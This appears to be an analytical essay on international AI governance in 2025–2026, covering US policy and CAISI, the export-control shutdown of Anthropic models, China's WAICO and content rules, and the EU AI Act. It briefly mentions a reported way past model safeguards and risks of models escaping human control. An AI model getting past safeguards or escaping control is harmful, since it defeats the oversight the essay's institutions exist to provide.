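The Action Plan's section on international bodies is titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which manages internet domain names. The plan says too many of their efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, produced vague "codes of conduct" at odds with American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

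Only the last complaint is about China. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* concludes that the regulations and codes annoy the administration more, and the list of bodies supports this reading. The list includes the G7 and the OECD, and China belongs to neither, so Chinese votes cannot explain Washington's objections to them.

The plan directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It does not propose leaving any of the bodies. The administration wants strong influence in the organizations that write standards, but it does not want them to produce rules that bind American companies.

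The US government had already shown this attitude at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the United States was the leader in AI and that "our administration plans to keep it that way". Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, counted 20 uses of "America" in Vance's speech and one of "collaboration". The government had barred key AI policy staff from attending, including one who had represented the country at earlier summits. The delegates who went refused to sign the summit's only joint international statement.

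At the New Delhi summit a year later, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration rejected all global governance of AI. The United States endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration but did not back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence by experts from many countries. The case against global rules does not explain why the United States did not back the report, because the report places no duties on American companies.

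Technical cooperation still continued. CAISI hosted the International Network's members in San Diego. Two months later, in February 2026, the Network published its members' points of agreement on automated testing, days before the New Delhi summit. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains American participation in the Action Plan's words, as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

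### A new mandate for the testing centre

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and mandate. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

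CAISI kept much of the old institute's work. It was to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. According to the statement, it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors, and to follow the state of international competition.

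Under the last item, which covers foreign policy, CAISI is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". One small office therefore has to measure what models can do and defend the companies that make them against foreign regulators. These jobs can conflict, because a test that revealed a serious danger in an American model would give a foreign government a good reason to regulate it.

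CAISI's mandate does not let it require a company to submit a model, fine a company or stop a release. This fit the policy of 2025, when the administration thought too much regulation was the greater danger.

### From hands-off to testing before release

The policy changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems by itself. Anthropic had shared the model with about 50 organisations so they could fix their software. When it planned to add 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

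Under CAISI's agreements of May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI would supply models with few or no safeguards, on terms similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted in 2024. A model with safeguards may refuse to help with an attack that it is able to carry out, so evaluators have to test it without them to learn what a thief or a skilled user could get out of it. CAISI oversees a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies. No law required the companies to take part, and the administration did not publish the terms of the agreements or say what it would do if a model did badly.

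President Trump's executive order followed on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. An earlier version had allowed the government a much longer review, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

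*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a two-step process. First, they would develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Second, they would design a voluntary scheme giving the government 30 days of access before the developer shared the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

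The order binds federal agencies but not developers. Under its third section, nothing in the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order is also narrower than CAISI's mandate, because it covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have the main roles, while the Commerce Department advises through the director of NIST.

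### The 18-day shutdown

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway, under a different law, on export controls. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the episode in detail. Lutnick's letter to Amodei required a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic saw no way to comply without cutting off Americans too, so it switched off both models.

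The letter came after a hectic 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked the finding before the government acted. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company was already in conflict with the administration. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it tried to limit how the military could use its models. Rasser does not rely on the theory that the June order was retaliation, but the government had no standard procedure that could have ruled this out.

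The order was binding on Anthropic, but its legal basis was weak. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the "deemed export" rules, which can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a person who only types questions into a model. A Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser notes that the software never leaves the American server. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

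The ban on licensing in the June executive order did not protect Anthropic, because it applies only to the order's own section on frontier models and does not affect other laws. A company could therefore follow the voluntary scheme in full and still receive a letter like Lutnick's. In early July, officials were negotiating with developers over voluntary release standards that would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access to new models in the United States and abroad. Stan, who relays a Financial Times report on these talks, describes them as an attempt to formalise the June process.

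### CAISI at the end of 2026

By the autumn the administration had returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would strengthen its internal controls, bring in an independent outside auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, but for now a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty under it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord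 as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. CAISI was soon renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. In October Trump added a Super Intelligence Force, with four members under Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

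The centre was in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

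Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but a larger budget would not make suppressed findings any more useful to the public or foreign governments.

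Some work still reaches the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a compound. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) adds that the government chose the subject and that the partners kept the questions secret. The benchmark is useful, but it took 20 months and was the partnership's first.

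As of December 2026, the centre can test models that companies choose to share, develop methods, advise other agencies and represent the United States abroad. It cannot compel access or block a release. The Commerce Department has claimed the power to restrict a model through export controls, but that power belongs to the department, not the centre. The centre's legal position is fragile because the administration can change its name, leaders and tasks as it likes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. A House committee approved the bill in June, an early step towards passage.

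### Leading without joining

Critics accuse Washington of wanting to lead international bodies that it will not join or pay for. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, points out that customers can go elsewhere. Chinese companies give away strong open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which may suit a country worried about its independence better than a contract with an American supplier. The Action Plan acknowledges this competition and calls for the United States to have leading open models, but it lets developers decide whether to release them.

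Two analyses from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, find the same problem in how the plan treats allies. *Reading between the lines* welcomes the aim of countering China in governance bodies, but finds that the plan mostly treats partners as potential customers or obstacles. In the other, the Atlantic Council argues that governance is the weakest part of the American offer. It adds that the plan undermines efforts to reach consensus in the bodies Washington hopes to influence, and that America's broad export controls limit its ability to sell the full-stack packages.

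The administration can reply that it chooses carefully where to engage. It declined to sign a nonbinding statement in Paris and lost no legal right. It kept working in the International Network, whose guidance builds mainly on an American draft, and an American still chairs the main ISO committee on AI. On this view, the United States gets its methods adopted in bodies where technical skill counts and avoids political texts that other governments could later use against its companies.

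This is a good answer to the charge that Washington will not join international bodies. It belongs to most of the ones it criticises, and its refusals mainly concern summit statements and reports. The charge that it will not pay is harder to answer. CAISI has a small budget, no permanent head and no recent publications, so it will struggle to write the drafts and run the tests that bring influence in technical bodies. The UK's institute has about eight times the money, and the UK now coordinates the Network that CAISI founded. If the administration's goal is "US dominance" of standards, this is a failure on its own terms.

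Knight accepts much of the administration's case, including Vance's warning that strict foreign regulation could hurt American innovation. But she argues that the United States can influence foreign rules only if its experts help draft them. Unlike the administration, she therefore wants it to put more people into ISO and the Network and to help write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. She now works for Scale AI, which stands to gain from more government testing, but her argument does not depend on that.

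The June shutdown also damaged the export strategy, because Washington cut off foreign users for 18 days without publicly explaining why. A government that relies on an American model to run its hospitals or tax office needs to know that the model will stay available. Rasser proposes an AI security review agency established by law, with defined emergency powers, protection against industry influence, and a path towards the United States and its allies recognising each other's reviews. Mutual recognition would give foreign customers some of the certainty they lack. But it would also require Washington to agree with other governments on what a sound review is, and so to accept some of the shared rules it has tried to avoid.

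## China's case for rules made through the United Nations and a new international body

China's government wants global rules for AI that every state helps write. It regards the United Nations as the right place to write them and is founding a new organisation in Shanghai to work alongside the UN. It argues that a few countries should not govern a technology that affects every country, that poorer countries need access to AI as much as they need protection from it, and that a standard written under one country's leadership will protect that country's companies.

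### The argument in China's own documents

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The Initiative does not name the United States, but the US government had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China that same week. The Initiative also calls for testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it under human control, and holding talks within the UN about an international institution to govern it.

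The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025 at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, turns these principles into a list of tasks. Most concern development, such as building digital infrastructure, sharing open-source software and training people in poorer countries. On safety, the plan calls for risk assessments, testing systems and the exchange of information about threats. It leaves technical standards mainly to existing bodies (ISO, IEC and the ITU) and asks them to work faster. China's proposal therefore departs less from the present system than its talk of a new global order suggests.

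The demand that every state have a voice has wide appeal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the 2026 Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. But giving every state a voice also affects what the rules will cover. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body in which only governments vote will probably give development more weight than one in which scientists and civil society also have a say. China's priorities are thus closer to those of most governments than the UN's critics in Washington tend to admit, but those governments may not represent everyone affected by AI.

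American officials have supplied good evidence for the third part of China's case. CAISI's stated mandate is to pursue American dominance of standards, and Hassabis's tests would apply to Chinese models even though China has no stated role in designing the tests. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that such tests might be used against Chinese companies.

But the same reasoning applies to Chinese leadership. Wong and Fedasiuk, two fellows of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warn in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that if other countries copied Chinese rules, Chinese products would already comply while American companies would need a separate version for each market. China's argument is therefore a good reason to share control over standards, but not to prefer a body that China founded and hosts.

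### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xi announced the result the next day at the opening of the AI conference. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development".

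Besides China, the first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and the rest came from Africa and Asia, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). No country had formally announced its membership before that day. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

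Some countries on the list also have ties to the United States. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference three weeks after his country joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Kenya also signed the WAICO agreement, and its AI institute is one of the ten foreign institutes on which OpenAI wants to build US-led standards. These governments seem to want whatever each side offers.

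#### What the agreement provides

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) explains. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through it article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

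- match countries that need AI products or services with countries that can supply them
- help members build up their own skills and institutions
- align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source software
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

WAICO could help its members agree on a method for evaluating models, but its listed functions do not include inspection or testing. Nor do they give it the power to demand a model from a developer or penalise a country that ignores the method. In this respect, it resembles OpenAI's September plan more than the International Atomic Energy Agency.

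A Council of all the members makes the decisions, with support from a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must be present. The Council tries to decide by consensus, and if that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founding members joined and only the minimum of 26 came to a meeting, 18 votes could pass a proposal. China would have one vote and no veto under these rules, so its influence is more likely to come from money, staff and the organisation's location.

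WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for post, with possible allowances for poorer countries. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore help pay for work on the standards that govern its products. Critics of an industry-funded body in the United States would have the same objection to WAICO.

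Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO will write binding rules, which the UN's AI bodies cannot do, but China has so far promised the opposite. Sun and Zhou's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. It says members can still work with anyone else and will face no unnecessary constraints on their AI development. The report lists three priorities, which do not include technical standards: building capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand through practical projects, and supporting the UN. By contrast, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, puts harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. The members have yet to settle how much of WAICO's work will go into standards.

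#### What it had done by December 2026

WAICO had signatures, a host city and one known ratification. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would push for the organisation to start operating, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

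The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it needed two more after China's. As of early December, WAICO does not appear to have legally begun its work, and it has no tests, standards or training programmes of its own. Magliveras thinks the low threshold could cause trouble later. If only three countries ratified at first, two of them could meet as the Council and take decisions for an organisation that calls itself global. If no others then ratified, WAICO's future would be in doubt.

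### What China means by AI safety

Chinese officials use "AI safety" for two kinds of danger that Western governments mostly treat separately. One is technical or catastrophic, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon or that escapes human control. The other is political, such as a chatbot that contradicts the Communist Party about Taiwan. The same documents often cover both, and the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

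A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as guidance in September 2025. Its listed risks include the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over advanced systems, both of which American or British evaluators would readily recognise. But Wong and Fedasiuk point out that the Framework also lists threats to "social stability, public safety, and ideological safety", and suggests that people step in to filter inappropriate outputs. It makes national sovereignty a governing principle and counts non-interference in a country's political system among the foundations of trustworthy AI.

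China's binding rules are more political. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023, a model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values", and its developer must enter it in a public registry before launch. This gives the Chinese state firm control over a product before its release, which the US government lacks. However, only models offered to the public must be registered. A Chinese laboratory would not have to register a powerful model it used only for its own research, even though such a model could be stolen or escape control.

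A technical document called TC260-003 specifies how developers should meet these requirements. For each source of training data, a developer checks a sample of 4,000 items for "illegal and negative" information, which covers obscenity and discrimination as well as politics. If more than 5 per cent of the items contain it, the developer may not use the source. TC260-003 also sets out how to score a model's answers and how the model should respond to sensitive questions, and it directs developers to suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers.

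Much of this procedure would work just as well against catastrophic risks. A developer could use the same kind of sampling to find and remove instructions for making dangerous viruses, and suspend users who kept asking for them. Another country could borrow the method and write its own list of forbidden material, so parts of a Chinese standard could be useful elsewhere despite its political purpose.

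#### "Sensitive politics" in a safety benchmark

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has built an AI Safety Benchmark that rates models in several categories. One of them, "content safety", includes "sensitive politics", which according to Wong and Fedasiuk covers questions about territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A model's answer about Taiwan could therefore affect its safety rating.

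This would be a serious problem for anyone who saw only a combined score. Suppose one model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas but discusses the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, while another does the reverse. If both subjects counted equally, the two models would get the same combined safety score. A foreign buyer would need the score for each category, and preferably the questions, before relying on the result.

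The question matters more now that CAICT is asking other countries to pool their tests with its own through the initiative it launched in July 2026. Partners could use its technical tests without the political ones only if CAICT kept the two separate.

### China's counterpart to the national AI institutes

China has no single government laboratory like the UK AI Security Institute. Instead, a group of leading Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

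CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, research groups under the industry ministry, and Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science), and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues think that many of these people are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and see CnAISDA as a victory for a small group of scientists who have warned of such dangers since the late 2010s.

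The association's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. As of mid-2025 it did not test frontier models itself, but some of its members did, including CAICT, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their tests checked for problems ranging from damage to China's national image to helping users make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge.

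The network form lets the government avoid choosing one institution over its rivals, and it lets experts discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners without placing new duties on Chinese developers. The arrangement is weaker for those foreigners because CnAISDA's formal relationship with the government is unclear, although its leaders say credibly that the government supports them. A British institute that agreed on a test with CnAISDA could not assume that DeepSeek would have to take it. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. China remains outside the International Network.

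### China's response to the American proposals

China's government does not appear to have replied publicly to Hassabis's plan of July 2026 or OpenAI's of September, and no prominent Chinese expert seems to have answered either in detail. Xi announced WAICO three days after Hassabis published his essay, but the timing was a coincidence, since China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), a digest of a Gizmodo article, asks whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards, but quotes no Chinese answer.

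Judging by its earlier documents, China would probably object to a forum for democracies as one of the "exclusive groups" that the 2023 Initiative opposes. It would probably also regard a forum that rewarded compliance with access to American models as using a technological monopoly. OpenAI's May 2026 idea of a US-led body with China as a member would address part of this objection, but China would still be joining an organisation led by its rival.

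Chinese state media have begun to treat standards as a subject for diplomacy. People's Daily's *让人工智能标准成为国际合作“通用语言”* (2026), published in the party newspaper's overseas edition on 1 December, argues that international cooperation is moving from discussing technology to writing rules, and that countries should also consider how everyone can use the rules afterwards. This position allows for talks between experts on a particular test, even if China rejects American leadership of the whole effort. Chinese and American officials began a round of talks on AI safety in the week that OpenAI published its plan.

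China may also benefit from staying silent, because a direct rejection would raise questions about what it would accept instead, such as whether it would let foreign evaluators test Chinese models before release. WAICO's functions do not require China to answer those questions.

### Is the diplomacy more than a performance?

Many foreign observers suspect that China's initiatives are mostly for show. Since 2023 China has produced an Initiative, a capacity-building plan, an Action Plan and an agreement to found WAICO, none of which requires a Chinese developer to show a frontier model to anyone abroad. CnAISDA represents China on safety but does not test models itself. The promise that WAICO will bring no unnecessary constraints may reassure governments that want to develop AI, but it fits poorly with WAICO's other purpose of dealing with AI's dangers.

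China's defenders can point first to its laws. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* contrasts China's pre-deployment checks and labelling of AI-generated content with America's reliance on fragmented rules and voluntary promises. The contrast is fair, since Chinese developers face legal duties that American ones still do not. WAICO has also moved fairly quickly for a treaty organisation, gaining its first signatures less than a year after it was proposed. The self-regulatory body that the American developers are planning has not opened either.

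The defence is stronger for China's domestic rules and overseas projects than for its work on frontier risk. The domestic rules are real, but they mainly govern the content that AI services offered to the public may produce. The overseas projects are also real, and poorer countries may care about them more than about tests for loss of control. But China has not made a commitment on frontier risk that foreigners could check. The Chinese government could make one without waiting for WAICO, for example by giving CnAISDA a clear legal mandate and publishing test results for the most capable Chinese models.

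Wong and Fedasiuk, who are critical of the Chinese government, argue that even if China's diplomacy has been more performance than substance, China still gains goodwill and influence from it while the United States stays away.

### Safety for the public or for the party

A more serious charge is that China's rules protect the Communist Party. Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that Chinese regulators have so far seen the safety of models "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". The requirement for socialist values and the category of "sensitive politics" are hard to explain otherwise. The rules also affect users abroad, because DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat the official position on Taiwan. Removing the basic filters from a downloaded copy does not fully solve this, because developers also selected the model's training data under Chinese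 rules.

One reply is that every country restricts some content, and China's principle of sovereignty lets each decide what to restrict. The 2023 Initiative asks suppliers to respect the laws of the countries where they sell. On this view, Kenya could join WAICO, adopt a common test for chemical weapons and keep its own rules on political speech. The reply is legally sound, but it does less for a Kenyan student who asks a Chinese model about Chinese history, because the model is built to withhold answers even where Kenyan law allows them. The principle also gives sovereignty to governments, so a ruler who wanted to censor a chatbot's answers about an election could appeal to it.

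Another reply is that a state that can keep a chatbot off the market for political reasons could do the same to one that helps terrorists. China already has a registry, checks and developers who are used to obeying, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the conditions for registration more easily than the United States could build such a system from scratch. This is probably the best answer to the criticism, but it describes what China could do, and the rules it enforces now give priority to political concerns.

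The practical question for other countries is whether they can separate China's technical safety standards from its political requirements. A shared method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks contains no party doctrine, and rejecting one because Chinese engineers wrote it would be foolish. But nobody could earn a certificate that a model is "safe" under all of China's rules without also meeting the political requirements.

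### What developing countries gain

China's offer starts with equipment and skills, including computing power, data centres, joint laboratories and training programmes, often at low cost. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, Chinese companies have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. Only part of that sum relates to AI, since it also covers telephone networks and "smart city" surveillance systems. But a government short of electricity, fast networks and engineers has little use for a safety standard until it has AI systems to apply it to.

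Southeast Asia shows how such projects can bring rules with them. In September 2025, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to launch an AI safety network in 2026, ease cross-border data flows, and pursue a joint plan for spreading AI through their economies. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. A small ministry without experts to write its own standard gets a finished one, along with equipment that already meets it. This is convenient, but it also makes it harder to change suppliers later.

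WAICO also gives its members a formal voice. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026), written for a Chinese state outlet, Pakistani columnist Hasan Muhammad argues that one-sided governance is giving way to something more representative. Togo, which had no such voice at the lunch in Évian, will have the same vote in the Council as China and was involved early enough to help shape the rules of procedure.

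Members give up little by joining. They can leave with a year's notice, and they remain free to buy American chips or take part in American programmes. A government can also use its membership to bargain, because Washington may offer better terms to a country that has an alternative. Having an alternative has become more valuable since the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. If a country runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, nobody abroad can switch it off.

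It is less certain whether these countries will also gain influence over the technology. The UN's scientific panel argued in its first report that the gap between rich and poor countries in AI comes from unequal power to shape the technology's development as well as from unequal access. A data centre built and run by a foreign company gives a country access, but to gain some of that power, the country would need its own engineers who could test a Chinese or American model in local languages, find its faults and explain to a standards committee what should change. WAICO's members could make training these engineers the organisation's first project, and they have good reason to insist on it before the Secretariat sets its programme.

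## The case of Europe and the middle powers for rules that neither superpower controls

European governments and other middle powers argue that the people who bear the risks of frontier models should have a say in the rules. A model built in California could help an attacker shut down a hospital in Dublin, but Irish voters have no influence over the American agencies that decide whether to test it. These governments also argue that no country should depend on the goodwill of the United States and China, which build most of the models. They got an example of this dependence in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take its best models offline worldwide.

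The two concerns need different remedies. A vote on a safety standard would give Ireland some influence over how developers test a model, but it would not stop a foreign government from switching the model off. To protect itself against a shutoff, a country needs either alternative suppliers or its own computers and models. Shared rules mainly address the first concern, and the middle powers have pursued them through EU law, declarations among willing governments, and the United Nations.

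### How the EU's rules fit together

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models that many systems run on. A system that sorts job applicants or helps control a medical device, for example, can count as "high-risk". Its provider must then manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it.

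The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, whatever people use the model for. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

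These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models must comply by August 2027. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to withdraw the model from the EU market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

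The Act does not explain how to test a frontier model. A code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under its safety chapter, developers must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Before release, a developer sends the AI Office a report on the model and, in most cases, brings in outside evaluators. The developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and has up to 15 days for some other incidents. The code mostly regulates process. It sets no common threshold for acceptable risk, so each developer decides how much risk to accept and must justify that decision to the AI Office.

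Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties, but it must find another way to show that it meets them.

CEN and CENELEC write the third kind of text, harmonised standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a company selling software that ranks job applicants has followed the standard on data quality, for example, a regulator can still challenge the software but has to show what is wrong with it despite the standard. A competitor can ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but this will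 usually take more time and lawyers. Most companies therefore treat harmonised standards as the normal route to the market, even though they are voluntary.

| Text | Who writes it | What it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU legislators | Certain uses of AI, and general-purpose models | Binding |
| Code of practice | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | General-purpose models | Voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show compliance |
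| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | High-risk systems, under the Commission's 2023 request | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them |

Following the code of practice does not give developers a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act, they can use the code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard for their models exists, and the Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC did not include one. Europe's detailed rules for the most dangerous models are therefore in a voluntary code that lets developers set their own risk limits.

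### Testing the Brussels effect on frontier AI

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book of that name. The term describes how EU rules spread through the market without any treaty. A foreign company changes its product to comply with EU law, then sells that version everywhere because making one version is cheaper than making two. It may then lobby its own government to adopt the rule, so that competitors at home have the same costs.

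Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen:

- The EU market is large enough that companies will not give it up.
- The EU has the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules.
- It has the political will to make strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move out of reach, such as consumers, unlike capital, which can.
- Companies cannot easily make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

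The EU's market of about 450 million people meets the first condition, since every leading American developer wants to sell there. But a developer can make Europeans wait, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its newest multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. European governments would find a long delay harder to tolerate if their banks and power companies needed the model to defend against cyberattacks.

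Europe has more legal power than expertise. The AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on testing models. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models are also only four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

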